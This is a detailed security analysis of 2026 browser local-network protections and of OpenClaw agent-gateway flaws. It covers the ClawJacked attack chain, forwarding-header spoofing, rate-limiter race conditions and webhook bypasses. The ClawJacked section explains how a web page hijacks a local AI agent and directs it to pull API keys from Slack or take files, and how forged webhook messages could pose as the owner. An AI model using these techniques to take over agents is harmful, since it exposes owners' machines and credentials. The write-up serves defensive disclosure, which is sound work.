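For about six months, Chrome asked for permission before a page sent an ordinary request to a local program but not before it opened a WebSocket. The OpenClaw takeover happened during that period. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) set out the plan to close the gap in Chrome 147. Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets*, written for customers whose network tests were affected, confirms that the change took effect. The Edge date comes from Microsoft. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) announced the default, and CyberInsider reported the extension to WebSockets.

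Safari probably does not have the prompt yet. Apple has expressed support for the idea, but *Implement Local Network Access* (Reno, 2023), the task in its browser engine's public tracker, was still marked "new" in August 2026. A developer who relied on browsers to protect a local agent would therefore leave Safari users exposed, along with anyone using an older version of another browser.

### What the prompt leaves open

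The user may click Allow when prompted. Thomson (2025), reviewing the design for the Technical Architecture Group of the web standards body W3C, called the prompt "almost exactly the wrong thing to be asking people to decide". He argued that people do not naturally understand the question, that the permission is very broad, and that refusing often breaks the site. The group still accepted that a prompt was probably the only option, and some members thought better wording could produce meaningful consent.

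The permission's breadth matters most for agents. The draft lets browsers give a site access to every local address at once, and Chrome's wording refers to apps and services in general. Someone who allows an online shop to reach a printing program may therefore also allow scripts on the shop's page to try to connect to the agent gateway. A company administrator can approve sites in advance, in which case the user sees no prompt.

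Van Ieperen worries that frequent prompts will teach people to click Allow without reading, but the figures so far give this limited support. He visited 45,000 popular websites and found 73 attempts to reach local addresses, and Chromium's developers put WebSocket connections to such addresses at about 0.1% of page loads. Most people will rarely see the prompt, though they won't necessarily find an unfamiliar question easier to answer.

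Chrome checks requests from public addresses, but not those that a page on the local network sends to the visitor's own machine. The login page of a hotel's Wi-Fi could therefore still probe a guest's laptop for an agent. WICG treats this as a lesser risk because the attacker must already be on the same network, and the draft leaves room to extend the check later. Chrome also skips the check when a page opens a local address in the whole tab or a new window, which is a problem for any program that acts on a command in a URL. Van Ieperen mentions a new form of DNS rebinding that uses this route, though he had not tested it, and the new window makes the attack easier to notice.

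A proxy can cause a browser to misidentify where traffic comes from, as it can with a gateway. Chrome treats a page that arrives through a proxy as if it came from the proxy's address. If the proxy runs on the same computer as the browser, as some filtering and debugging tools do, Chrome counts a page from the public internet as a loopback page, which needs no permission to contact 127.0.0.1. WICG expects such cases to be fairly rare.

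Van Ieperen also found a way to pass data to a local program in Chrome 144 without triggering the prompt. His page tried to open an encrypted connection and hid the data in the hostname that the browser sends first. This works for tracking, where the local program is designed to read the data the website sends this way. It would not deliver a command to an agent gateway, which ignores connections it cannot complete.

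Many Android apps display web pages through a component called WebView, which could not show the prompt when Chrome's developers began testing it. According to Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*, WebView therefore granted the permission to every page. The plan for WebSockets in 2026 still excluded WebView. Even a browser that fully supports the prompt needs someone to answer it, and there may be no one to do so when an agent operates the browser.

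## Exempting local connections: the OpenClaw flaw of February 2026

In February 2026, OpenClaw's gateway had three safeguards that can help keep out a hostile web page: an Origin check, a rate limit and a pairing prompt. Each had an exception that a web page could use. Oasis Security combined these exceptions into an attack called ClawJacked, which took over a person's agent after that person opened a web page, and published its account on 26 February. The flaw affects OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.24, and version 2026.2.25 fixes it. Its identifiers are GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4 on GitHub and CVE-2026-32025.

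### From a web page to the agent

Suppose a developer protects the gateway with a password and then visits a page that an attacker controls. A script in the page opens a WebSocket to port 18789 on 127.0.0.1, a kind of connection that browsers did not yet restrict. The connection comes from the developer's own browser, so it reaches the gateway even if the gateway listens only on loopback.

The browser sends the page's origin with the connection, so the gateway could have refused the connection. But the gateway enforced its Origin check only for certain clients, chiefly the dashboard and the web chat. Each client states its name in the connection request, so the script could avoid the check by giving a different name. The developers probably expected all the other clients to be ordinary programs, for which an Origin check proves nothing. The gateway should have used the Origin header, not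 the client's stated name, to determine whether a caller was a browser.

The script then guesses the password. In its tests, Oasis Security sustained hundreds of guesses a second from JavaScript in a browser. It found that the gateway's rate limiter ignored failed attempts from loopback, so the gateway did not count, slow or log them. Buerbaumer and Steinberger's *feat(gateway): add auth rate-limiting &amp; brute-force protection*, which added the limiter, exempted loopback for the sake of the command line.

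The same change made the limiter optional. The gateway created one only if the owner had configured it, so that existing installations would behave as before. Owners who had not configured one had no limiter, so the loopback exemption made no difference to them. Oasis Security mentions only the exemption. OpenClaw now has a default limit, but it did not protect these owners in February.

Even with the right password, the script was an unfamiliar device, which the owner would normally have to approve. On local connections, however, the gateway approved both new devices and paired devices' requests for wider permissions without a prompt. The script could therefore register as a trusted device and receive administrator permissions.

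From then on, the script can give the agent instructions and read its answers. It can also read the gateway's configuration and logs, and list the other connected devices. Oasis Security says an attacker might ask the agent to search the developer's Slack history for API keys, or to take files from a connected device. Oasis carried out the whole attack from an unrelated website, but does not report which password it guessed or how long that took. It considers the result equivalent to a takeover of the whole workstation for a developer with typical integrations, which seems fair because the agent can run shell commands without asking the owner.

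### What one strict check would have changed

The attack was quick and silent only because OpenClaw made all three exceptions. The table shows what would probably have happened if OpenClaw had removed only one of them.

| Exception | Likely reason for it | Effect of removing only this one |
|---|---|---|
| No Origin check for some clients | Programs outside a browser have no page origin | The gateway refuses the page, even if it has the right password |
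| No limit on local failures | A wrong password should not lock out the command line | The page gets about 20 guesses in ten minutes instead of 180,000 |
| No prompt for new local devices | The owner has usually just installed them | The page finds the password but has to wait for the owner's approval |

The figures in the middle row compare OpenClaw's present default lockout with 300 guesses a second.

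The Origin check would have stopped the attack. A rate limit would only have slowed it, because a page left open all day could still make nearly 2,900 guesses. But the limit would have protected most passwords during a short visit.

The pairing prompt would have depended on the owner, who might have approved the request by mistake. It may also have been possible to bypass the prompt. The release notes for OpenClaw 2026.2.25 list a separate fix for a flaw that let unpaired devices with the shared token give themselves operator permissions. The notes mention only the token, so it is unclear whether a caller with a guessed password could have done the same.

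A randomly generated token would have stopped the attack even with all three exceptions in place, because the page could not realistically have guessed it.

### The three changes in version 2026.2.25

According to Oasis Security, the developers produced a fix within 24 hours of its report. The code change, OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): harden browser websocket auth chain*, removed the three exceptions for browsers but kept them for other local programs. The gateway now treats any client that sends an Origin header as a browser, whatever name the client gives.

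The Origin check now covers every browser that connects directly, not just the dashboard and the web chat. One test added with the change connects from a page at attacker.example with the correct token, and the gateway must still refuse the connection.

The gateway also creates a limiter for browser connections, even if the owner has not configured one, and this limiter counts failures from loopback. It is mainly a second line of defence, since the gateway checks the origin before the password and rejects a page from an unapproved website before it can try a password. The limiter could still matter for a page that passes the Origin check, such as one that another program serves from localhost. In the first version, all local browser connections shared one count, so such a page could have locked the owner out of the dashboard. OpenClaw later gave each origin its own count.

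Finally, the gateway no longer silently pairs a local browser client unless it is the dashboard or the web chat. In the test for this change, a browser client using another name presents the correct token and asks for administrator permissions. The gateway must refuse the connection and store a pairing request for the owner.

After the fix, the gateway still skipped the new Origin check for connections with proxy headers, so that trusted reverse proxies would keep working. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) rates this flaw 8.1, or high. It affected gateways that leave the login to a proxy in front of them. If a user with access through the proxy visited a hostile page, the page could connect under that user's identity and obtain administrator permissions without guessing a password. Version 2026.3.11 applies the Origin check to every browser connection, with or without a proxy.

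### "Any website", but not any gateway

Oasis Security describes a flaw that let "any website" take control of a developer's agent without plugins, extensions or user interaction. The maintainers call it "serious, but conditional" in their advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) reproduces. They list four conditions:

- The gateway is reachable on loopback, which is the default.
- The owner has chosen a password rather than a token.
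- The owner opens a page that the attacker controls.
- The attacker can guess the password in a feasible number of attempts.

The two accounts agree on how the attack works. "Any website" is accurate in that the attacker can use any site they own or have broken into. The visitor has to open the page but does not need to click on anything. Oasis Security's introduction describes the flaw as affecting the bare gateway "running exactly as documented", but its example starts with a gateway protected by a password.

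Oasis Security's claim that a password chosen by a person "doesn't stand a chance" is too strong. It estimates that a web page could try a list of common passwords in under a second, but at hundreds of guesses a second, such a list can contain only a few hundred entries. In ten minutes, a page could try a dictionary of about 180,000 entries, but a long, unusual passphrase would probably not be in it. Oasis Security also sells software for controlling what agents may access, and recommends it at the end of the post, so it has some interest in making the flaw sound widespread, while the maintainers have an interest in making it sound limited.

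The password condition probably excludes most installations. As of October 2026, OpenClaw's setup generates a token by default. This was probably already true in February, because the maintainers' list of conditions marked loopback as the default but not password mode.

Some owners had a good reason to use a password. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* tells owners to switch to password mode before moving an older setup to Funnel, a Tailscale service that makes a gateway reachable from the public internet. Nobody seems to have published how many gateways used passwords in February, or how many of those passwords were weak. The maintainers' description therefore seems more accurate for a typical installation, but an owner with a short, common password was about as exposed as Oasis Security claims.

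### Why the severity scores differ

Oasis Security reports that OpenClaw's team classified the flaw as high severity, and SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* repeats this. But the published advisory rates the flaw as moderate. Other assessments also differ, though all use versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10.

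| Assessment | Score | Where the attacker starts | Does the victim have to do anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 7.5, high | On the network, without an account | Yes |
| OSV, CVSS version 4 | 5.7, medium | On the machine, with limited access | No |
| GitLab | 4.7, medium | On the machine, with limited access | No |

The high score comes from *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.25* (2026), the official CVE record by VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE number. OSV also lists a score of 7.5 under CVSS version 3. The lowest score is from GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026).

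The disagreement is mostly about whether to treat a script in a web page as a local attacker. The two medium scores are based on the assumptions that the script is a local attacker and that the attack reveals no confidential information. Neither assumption fits the attack well, because the attacker starts with a website and no access to the machine, the victim has to open a page, and a successful attacker can read the gateway's configuration. The score of 7.5 is therefore more convincing. It does not measure how many gateways met the conditions, so it is compatible with the maintainers' view that most owners were not at risk.

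### Known attacks and a mistaken identifier

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using ClawJacked against a real user. On 20 March 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added an assessment to the CVE record that lists exploitation as "none". CVEfeed, a site that tracks software flaws, has since listed three public demonstrations of the attack on its page *CVE-2026-32025*. These make outdated gateways easier to attack, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked one.

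The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attacks happened. The gateway did not log failed guesses from loopback, so an attacker could have made thousands of them without leaving a record. An owner who used a weak password before updating should check the list of paired devices for unfamiliar entries and change the password. The update prevents new attacks of this kind but would not necessarily remove a device the gateway had already accepted.

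Several publications give ClawJacked the wrong identifier, CVE-2026-25253, which makes it harder to search for reports of attacks. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, makes this mistake, as does the news site Claw Times, which also describes the attack as coming from a malicious add-on. CVE-2026-25253 is an earlier flaw that let a web page steal the gateway's token. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. An owner who looks up the wrong number could conclude that 2026.1.29 is safe, but that version is still vulnerable to ClawJacked.

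### Whether local callers deserve trust

The case for trusting local connections assumes that anyone who can run code on the owner's machine already controls it. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each gateway. A malicious program running under that person's account could read the token, replace the gateway with an altered copy, or run shell commands without using the agent. Oasis Security agrees that trusting local connections makes sense for OpenClaw's intended clients, such as the command line and the companion app.

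But "code on the machine" also includes a script in a browser tab, which the browser prevents from reading files or starting programs. If a gateway trusts the script because it connects from a local address, the script can do both through the gateway.

On a shared computer, a program in one person's account can normally connect to a gateway in another's, even if it cannot read that person's files. Some sandboxed programs can also use the network but have little access to the disk. The secret is a barrier to these programs, as it is to a web page, and unlimited guessing weakens it.

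OpenClaw's developers had accepted part of this argument before they fixed ClawJacked. OSV's *GHSA-pfv7-rr5m-qmv6* describes a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.17 that let a local program connect without a token to the relay between OpenClaw and its browser extension. The developers rated the flaw moderate and started requiring the token, which would have been pointless if every local program already had full control of the machine. They also wrote that loopback and origin checks should serve "as defense-in-depth, not as authentication".

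Miggo's *GHSA-mr32-vwc2-5j6h* describes another flaw in the same relay, which checked that a connection came from loopback but did not require a secret or block web pages. If the user visited a hostile site with the extension running, the site could potentially obtain login cookies from other open tabs. The fix added a secret and an Origin check. NVD's *CVE-2026-26317* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classifies a separate OpenClaw flaw as cross-site request forgery. The developers fixed that flaw in version 2026.2.14.

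Browsers reliably send an Origin header when they open a WebSocket, so OpenClaw could withdraw the exceptions from web pages without affecting the command line. This does not help against a sandboxed program or one in another user's account, because such a program can leave out the header.

OpenClaw has since narrowed its trust in local callers but not removed it. According to the release notes for OpenClaw 2026.3.31-beta.1, when a gateway relies on a proxy for login, programs on the same machine that bypass the proxy must now present the configured token. Previously, the gateway let them in automatically.

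OpenClaw now delays replies to ordinary local programs after wrong guesses, but acknowledges that this has a limited effect. The gateway checks each password before it delays the reply, so an attacker can open many local connections and test many passwords at once. The strength of the secret therefore still matters most. OpenClaw's security audit, a command that looks for risky settings, now warns owners whose token or password is shorter than 24 characters.

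## Ways around a rate limiter that is switched on

ClawJacked worked partly because OpenClaw's rate limiter was optional and ignored failed attempts from the same machine. Other OpenClaw advisories from 2026 describe ways to bypass a limiter that was switched on and should have applied to the attacker. A limiter has to attribute each attempt to the right caller and count every failure, and OpenClaw's developers made mistakes in both tasks. Some mistakes in identifying the caller were more serious because they let an attacker skip the login, so there were no failed attempts to count.

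OpenClaw's maintainers label each flaw low, moderate, high or critical in their GitHub advisories. These labels do not always match the CVSS scores in other databases, as happened with ClawJacked.

### Reading a forwarding header from the wrong end

A gateway behind a reverse proxy reads the caller's address from the X-Forwarded-For header so that outside callers do not all share one rate limit. It does this only when the connection comes from a proxy the owner has listed as trusted.

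The header can hold several addresses. Each proxy usually adds, at the right-hand end, the address of whoever connected to it. The caller can also send a header that already contains an address, which may be false.

Suppose an attacker at 203.0.113.9 reaches the gateway through an outer proxy at 10.0.0.4 and an inner proxy at 10.0.0.5. The owner has listed both proxies as trusted.

| Step | Contents of X-Forwarded-For |
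|---|---|
| The attacker sends a request with an invented address | 198.51.100.1 |
| The outer proxy adds the attacker's address | 198.51.100.1, 203.0.113.9 |
| The inner proxy adds the outer proxy's address | 198.51.100.1, 203.0.113.9, 10.0.0.4 |

A gateway that takes the left-most address counts the attempt under 198.51.100.1, which the attacker made up. According to OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026), OpenClaw did this in versions up to 2026.2.19-2. The attacker could get a new allowance by writing a different address in each request. If the limiter locks out an address after ten failures, 1,000 invented addresses are enough to try 10,000 common passwords. The attacker could also write the owner's real address, fail ten times and lock the owner out.

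Reading from the right gives a different result:

1. The connection comes from 10.0.0.5, a trusted proxy, so the gateway can rely on the last address in the header, which that proxy added.
2. The last address is 10.0.0.4, another trusted proxy, so the gateway can also rely on the address before it.
3. That address is 203.0.113.9, which is not on the trusted list. The gateway treats it as the caller and ignores everything further to the left.

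The attacker can still put invented addresses at the start of the header, but the gateway stops before it reaches them.

This method depends on an accurate list of proxies. If the owner forgets the outer proxy, the gateway stops at 10.0.0.4 and counts all outside callers together, so one attacker can lock them all out. If the list is too broad and covers every address beginning with 10, the gateway treats an attacker on the internal network as another proxy and moves on to an address that the attacker wrote.

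A proxy can also overwrite the header, replacing whatever the caller sent with the address the proxy saw. With a single proxy, the header then contains one true address, so reading it from either end gives the same result. OpenClaw's documentation already recommended overwriting the header, which the maintainers cite as a reason to rate the flaw less severe. They label it moderate, and version 2026.2.21 fixes it. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.21* labels it low but gives it a score of 6.3, which normally counts as medium.

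The wrong address could affect more than the limiter, because the gateway also used it to decide whether a caller was on a local or private network. OSV's *CVE-2026-32029* (2026) also mentions access rules based on addresses.

### A forged local address

Faking a public address gives an attacker a few more guesses, but faking a loopback address can remove the limit altogether, because the gateway deliberately exempts local callers from lockouts.

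GCVE's *GHSA-844J-XRRQ-WGH4* (2026), an entry in a European database of software flaws, reports that OpenClaw could accept a forged loopback address in a forwarding header as the caller's own if the owner had configured trusted proxies. OSV's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026) adds that a remote attacker posing as a local caller could bypass both the rate limiter and the login for the canvas, a visual workspace that the agent controls.

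Reading the header from the right does not prevent this if the proxy passes the caller's header on unchanged. If the attacker sends a header containing only 127.0.0.1 and the proxy adds nothing, the last address is one the attacker made up, even though the connection comes from a trusted proxy.

Since version 2026.3.22, the gateway has ignored loopback addresses in the header when identifying the caller, which is sensible because no caller on another machine has the address 127.0.0.1. When a proxy adds it legitimately, the request has usually passed between two proxies on the same machine. But if the proxy adds nothing to the header, an attacker could still invent public addresses, so the owner still has to configure the proxy to overwrite the header or add to it. The maintainers label this flaw moderate.

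### A proxy that makes strangers look local

A gateway can make the same mistake without reading any header. OpenClaw has an optional plugin for BlueBubbles, a program that relays iMessages from a Mac. BlueBubbles sends each message to a webhook, a web address where one program accepts events from another. The owner can set a password for the webhook so that strangers cannot send it messages.

GCVE's *GHSA-XC7W-V5X6-CC87* (2026) covers CVE-2026-29613, a flaw that made the webhook treat every loopback connection as authenticated without checking the password. If the owner runs Cloudflare Tunnel, which makes a local program reachable from the internet, on the same machine as the gateway, a stranger can send a made-up message to the public address without a password. The tunnel passes it to the gateway over loopback, and the gateway accepts it. The advisory names Tailscale Serve and Funnel,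 nginx and ngrok as other proxies that typically connect this way.

The attacker could inject any message or reaction. This is more serious than in an ordinary chat program because owners instruct the agent through messages, and a forged message could presumably claim to come from the owner. A rate limit on wrong passwords would not have helped, since the attacker never had to enter a password.

The maintainers rate the flaw as high severity, although it affected only owners who had installed the plugin and exposed its webhook through a proxy. OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* (2026) lists scores of 5.9 under CVSS version 3 and 8.2 under version 4. Both scores are for a difficult attack that lets the attacker forge data but not read any, so the difference comes mainly from how the two versions calculate severity.

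Version 2026.2.12 removed the exemption and required the configured password. AISLE, a security company that found what appears to be the same flaw, gives 2026.2.13 as the fixed version in *CVE-2026-26316*. The webhook also still had a path for owners who had set no password, which could admit strangers in some proxy arrangements. GCVE's *GHSA-5MX2-2MGW-X8RM* (2026) reports that the maintainers removed this path, and GitLab's duplicate of that advisory, *GHSA-vh4c-j2xv-9pv9* (2026), lists versions before 2026.2.21 as affected. For owners who use BlueBubbles, 2026.2.21 is therefore the version to treat as the first without these flaws, rather than 2026.2.12.

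One follow-up change made the webhook treat any request with a forwarding header as proxied and refuse it unless it included a password. OpenClaw now applies a similar rule to gateways that leave the login to a proxy. If a request arrives over loopback with a forwarding header, the gateway does not let it use the password login reserved for direct local callers.

This is safer than reading an address from the header, because an attacker who adds a forwarding header only loses privileges. The remaining risk is a proxy that sends no forwarding header, because the gateway then has no sign that the request came from outside.

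### Posing as the proxy

Some owners let a reverse proxy handle the whole login. The proxy checks who the user is and passes the name to the gateway in an identity header, such as X-Forwarded-User. The gateway accepts the name if the connection comes from an address on its list of trusted proxies.

If the proxy runs on the same machine, that list has to include 127.0.0.1, which every other program on the machine can also use. On a shared computer, a program in another person's account could connect directly to the gateway, put the owner's name in the identity header and receive the owner's permissions. *CVE-2026-53832*, an account of the flaw by the security company SecureLayer7, explains that the gateway checked the address but could not distinguish the proxy from another local program. As with BlueBubbles, the attacker did not need to guess a password, so a rate limiter made no difference.

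A web page could not easily do the same, because a script cannot add its own headers to a WebSocket connection, and the browser sends a preflight request before an ordinary cross-origin request that carries such a header. The flaw mainly concerned programs already running on the machine that should not have had the owner's authority.

Version 2026.5.18 fixes the flaw. According to OpenClaw, a gateway in this mode now rejects requests from loopback by default. An owner whose proxy runs on the same machine has to turn on the allowLoopback setting and list the loopback address as a trusted proxy.

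Turning the setting on brings back much of the risk, and OpenClaw warns that it extends trust to local processes. The owner can restrict which users may log in and require additional headers on every request. SecureLayer7 recommends requiring a header that another program could not easily forge, such as a signed statement from the proxy. This works only if something verifies the signature. If the gateway checks only that the header is present, a local program that knows the header's name can add it.

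GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8, or high. Corgea's *Duplicate Advisory* lists a withdrawn duplicate at 7.7. The higher score assumes a network attack that requires user action, which does not fit the advisory's description of a local program very well. But a high rating seems reasonable for a shared machine, since the attacker gets an operator's identity without knowing any secret.

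### Two spellings of one address

Even when the gateway has the caller's true address, it may count that address under more than one label. An address in the older format, IPv4, looks like 1.2.3.4. A program that accepts both IPv4 and the newer IPv6 traffic through one connection point often receives that same address in an IPv6 form, ::ffff:1.2.3.4.

OpenClaw's hooks are web addresses through which other programs can trigger the agent. Their rate limiter counted failed attempts by the text of the client's IP address, so it kept separate counts for 1.2.3.4 and ::ffff:1.2.3.4, which are two ways of writing the same address. According to OSV, an attacker who could connect in both forms could make 20 failed attempts under each, or 40 in 60 seconds. At that rate, trying 10,000 common passwords would take 4 hours 10 minutes instead of 8 hours 20 minutes.

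The remedy is to normalise addresses, converting every spelling to one standard form before looking up the count. IPv6 also needs this because the same address can be written in several ways. Both ::1 and 0:0:0:0:0:0:0:1, for example, are the loopback address. OpenClaw's developers moved the conversion into one shared function so that every part of the gateway would apply the same rules. The fix is in version 2026.2.22, and the maintainers rate the flaw as moderate.

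That label looks rather high for a flaw that only doubles the number of guesses, which is about what an attacker would gain from a second internet connection.

Normalisation also does not help against a caller who really has many addresses. Internet providers commonly give a home connection at least 2⁶⁴ IPv6 addresses, so a limiter that counts each one separately gives that caller a practically unlimited number of allowances. The limiter can avoid this by counting by the first half of the address, which normally identifies the network, but people on the same network then share an allowance.

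### A fake device token

A client can log in by sending both the shared secret and the device token it received at pairing, and an attacker could exploit how the gateway handled these logins.

According to GCVE's *GHSA-6P8R-6M93-557F* (2026), a fake device token let an attacker bypass the rate limit on the shared secret. The attacker could send a guessed password along with a random string in place of a device token. The gateway would reject both and refuse the login, but it would not count the wrong password toward the limit on password guesses, so the attacker could go on to try the next one.

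The exception may have been meant to avoid locking out a paired phone, which might still send the old password alongside a valid device token after the owner changes the password. The gateway should not lock out such a phone, but it would need to verify the device token before excusing the wrong password, because anyone can send a random string as a token.

Version 2026.3.31 fixes the flaw. The maintainers rate its severity as low in the advisory, while GitHub's database labels it moderate. OSV's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026) gives it a score of 6.3, or medium.

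### Webhooks that did not count wrong guesses

OpenClaw's webhook for Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging service, applied its rate limit too late. Zalo sends a secret with each message, and according to GCVE's *GHSA-5M9R-P9G7-679C* (2026), the webhook checked this secret first and limited only the requests that passed.

Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 guesses to find the secret. The webhook rejects each of the first 999 with status code 401, "Unauthorized", before it reaches the limiter. The thousandth guess is correct, so the limiter receives it and records one request. At 100 guesses a second, the attack takes ten seconds. The attacker can then send forged Zalo messages, and only these count toward the limit.

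Checking the secret before applying the limit makes some sense if the limiter is meant to stop an approved service from sending too many messages, but it doesn't protect against guessing. To limit guesses, the webhook has to check the caller's count before it checks the secret, and record a failure if the secret is wrong. Version 2026.3.12 applies the limit before the secret check. The maintainers label the flaw moderate.

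Under the new order, an attacker's wrong guesses can block genuine messages if a proxy makes all requests appear to come from one address. The guesses use up the shared allowance, and the webhook would then refuse messages from Zalo. Correct parsing of forwarding headers therefore matters here as well.

Four other webhooks also did not limit wrong guesses. OSV's *CVE-2026-35646* (2026) describes one that, in versions before 2026.3.25, rejected incorrect tokens without slowing the caller. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35646* (2026) identifies it as the webhook for Synology Chat, a messaging program that runs on Synology's storage devices. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35646* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium under two versions of CVSS, with scores of 6.3 and 4.8.

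The other three advisories are very similar:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-35628* (2026) covers the Telegram webhook in versions before 2026.3.25.
- GitLab's *GHSA-xq8g-hgh6-87hv* (2026) concerns password guesses against the BlueBubbles webhook, which had already needed several repairs for its trust in loopback.
- GitLab's *GHSA-9528-x887-j2fp* (2026) concerns Nextcloud Talk, where the caller proves knowledge of the secret with a signature. The webhook did not slow callers who sent wrong signatures.

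The webhook still needs a rate limit even though it checks signatures, because an attacker can guess secrets, calculate a signature from each, and see whether the webhook accepts it.

The databases published these five cases between 13 March and 9 April 2026. The repetition suggests that each messaging connection had its own code for checking secrets, so fixing one did not protect the others. An owner who read only the Zalo advisory might reasonably have concluded that a Telegram webhook was safe.

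### Two hundred guesses before the counter moves

A limiter can allow too many guesses even if it identifies the caller correctly, checks the failure count before checking the secret, and records every failure. This happens when several attempts pass the count check before the gateway records the first failure. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which operation finishes first.

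OpenClaw runs on Node.js, which normally executes one piece of a program's code at a time. If the gateway checked the count and immediately recorded the attempt, no other request could come between the two steps. But while the gateway waits for something, such as an answer from another program, Node.js starts on other requests.

Suppose the budget is 20 failures a minute and an attacker sends 200 requests at once, each with a different password. The times below are illustrative.

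| Time | What the gateway does | Failures on record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 milliseconds | Checks the count for each of the 200 requests, finds zero and lets the request continue | 0 |
| 5 to 50 milliseconds | Waits for information about the connections | 0 |
| 50 to 55 milliseconds | Compares all 200 passwords with the real one and records the failures | Up to 200 |
| After 55 milliseconds | Refuses further attempts until enough old failures expire | Up to 200 |

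If the attacker had sent the requests one after another, the gateway would have refused the twenty-first. Here it tests all 200, and if one guess is correct, the attacker gets in. The limiter detects that the caller has exceeded the limit only after the gateway has tested the guesses.

An attacker who can send m requests at once against a budget of L requests can test up to L − 1 + m passwords before the gateway refuses any. The attacker first makes L − 1 ordinary guesses, which leaves one place in the budget, and then sends the other m together while that place is still free. With L = 20 and m = 200, the attacker can test 219 passwords. Even at 200 guesses a minute, the attacker would get through a list of 10,000 passwords in 50 minutes.

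The number of connections the gateway accepts limits m. OpenClaw's current cap of 128 unauthenticated connections per address would reduce the burst if the attacker used WebSockets, but 128 is still more than six times the budget in this example.

OSV's *GHSA-25wv-8phj-8p7r* (2026) describes this kind of race in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.4.2, in the parts of the gateway that can work with Tailscale. The gateway can look up a connection's user through Tailscale, and the wait for the result probably made the race possible.

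A gateway can close such a gap by reserving a place in the budget before it starts to wait, and giving the place back if the password is correct. In the example, the first 20 requests would take the 20 places and the gateway would refuse the other 180. The gateway could also handle attempts under the same key one at a time, which is simpler to reason about, but an attacker who shares a key with the owner could make the owner wait in a long queue.

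Version 2026.4.4 fixes the flaw, which the maintainers rate as low severity. OSV's *CVE-2026-41913* (2026) gives it a medium score of 6.3, calculated for an attack over the network. The maintainers' advisory includes a score of 2.1 for a local attack.

### Why most of the ratings are low or moderate

The maintainers explain their view most clearly in the advisory on fake device tokens. They accept that the flaw was real, but think the practical risk is mostly to owners with weak shared passwords, because "strong shared tokens remain non-bruteforceable". This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a random token was safe even without a limit.

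Low and moderate ratings therefore seem fair for the gateway's main login, since most owners probably have a generated token. But the ratings don't account for each owner's setup, so an owner with a common password should update even when a flaw in the limiter is rated "low", or better, replace the password with a generated token.

The argument is weaker for webhooks. The Zalo advisory refers to "weak but policy-compliant" secrets, so OpenClaw accepted secrets an attacker could guess. The Nextcloud Talk advisory notes that the owner sets the secret and may choose a weak one. A strong token on the main login does not protect a webhook that has its own weak secret, so owners have to check each connection separately.

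A strong secret also does not help when the gateway skips the check. The BlueBubbles and identity-header flaws let the attacker in without a guess, so a 128-bit token would not have stopped either. This probably explains why both have high ratings despite affecting only particular configurations. The forged loopback address both weakened the limiter and bypassed the canvas login.

Automated scores are a poor substitute for this distinction. OSV's *GHSA-cxfr-3qp8-hpmw* (2026), a withdrawn duplicate of the Zalo advisory, lists a critical score of 9.8 beside a medium score of 6.9. An attacker has to guess the secret before sending forged messages, but the critical score is based on any attacker being able to easily read, change and disable everything the gateway controls. The score in the maintainers' advisory is too low, since it counts only a slight disruption of the service and leaves out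 the forged messages that the advisory describes.

Each rating also covers a single flaw, but an outdated gateway can have several at once. A gateway still running version 2026.2.19 would have had the misread forwarding headers, the double count for hooks, the uncounted webhook guesses and the race condition. A remote attacker could choose whichever worked best against that gateway's configuration.

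The table lists the main flaws in order of the version that fixed them, so version 2026.5.18 is the earliest that should include all the fixes. The severity labels are the maintainers' unless the table names another source.

| Flaw | Faulty rule | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-29613 | The BlueBubbles webhook accepts every loopback connection as authenticated | 2026.2.12, with later repairs | High |
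| GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph | The left-most address in X-Forwarded-For is the caller | 2026.2.21 | Moderate |
| GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw | Two spellings of an address are two callers | 2026.2.22 | Moderate |
| CVE-2026-34505 | The Zalo webhook limits only requests with the right secret | 2026.3.12 | Moderate |
| CVE-2026-35656 | A loopback address in a forwarding header can be the caller | 2026.3.22 | Moderate |
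| CVE-2026-35646 | The Synology Chat webhook does not limit wrong tokens | 2026.3.25 | Medium (INCIBE) |
| CVE-2026-41333 | A password guess sent with a fake device token escapes the shared limit | 2026.3.31 | Low in the maintainers' assessment, moderate on the label |
| CVE-2026-41913 | Simultaneous attempts can pass before the count changes | 2026.4.4 | Low |
| CVE-2026-53832 | Any program at the proxy's loopback address may state who the user is | 2026.5.18 | High (GitLab) |

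## When the agent itself is the local caller

ClawJacked depended on a person opening a hostile page in their own browser. An agent that browses the web also opens pages, often on the machine where its owner runs other developer tools. A script in one of those pages can try to reach the tools over loopback, and the owner may never see the page.

### Hardy's compiler

This is a version of the confused deputy problem, whose name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Hardy (1988) tells it as a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable code) in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there.

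SYSX also contained the company's billing records. One user told the compiler to write the debugging information to the billing file. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost the records.

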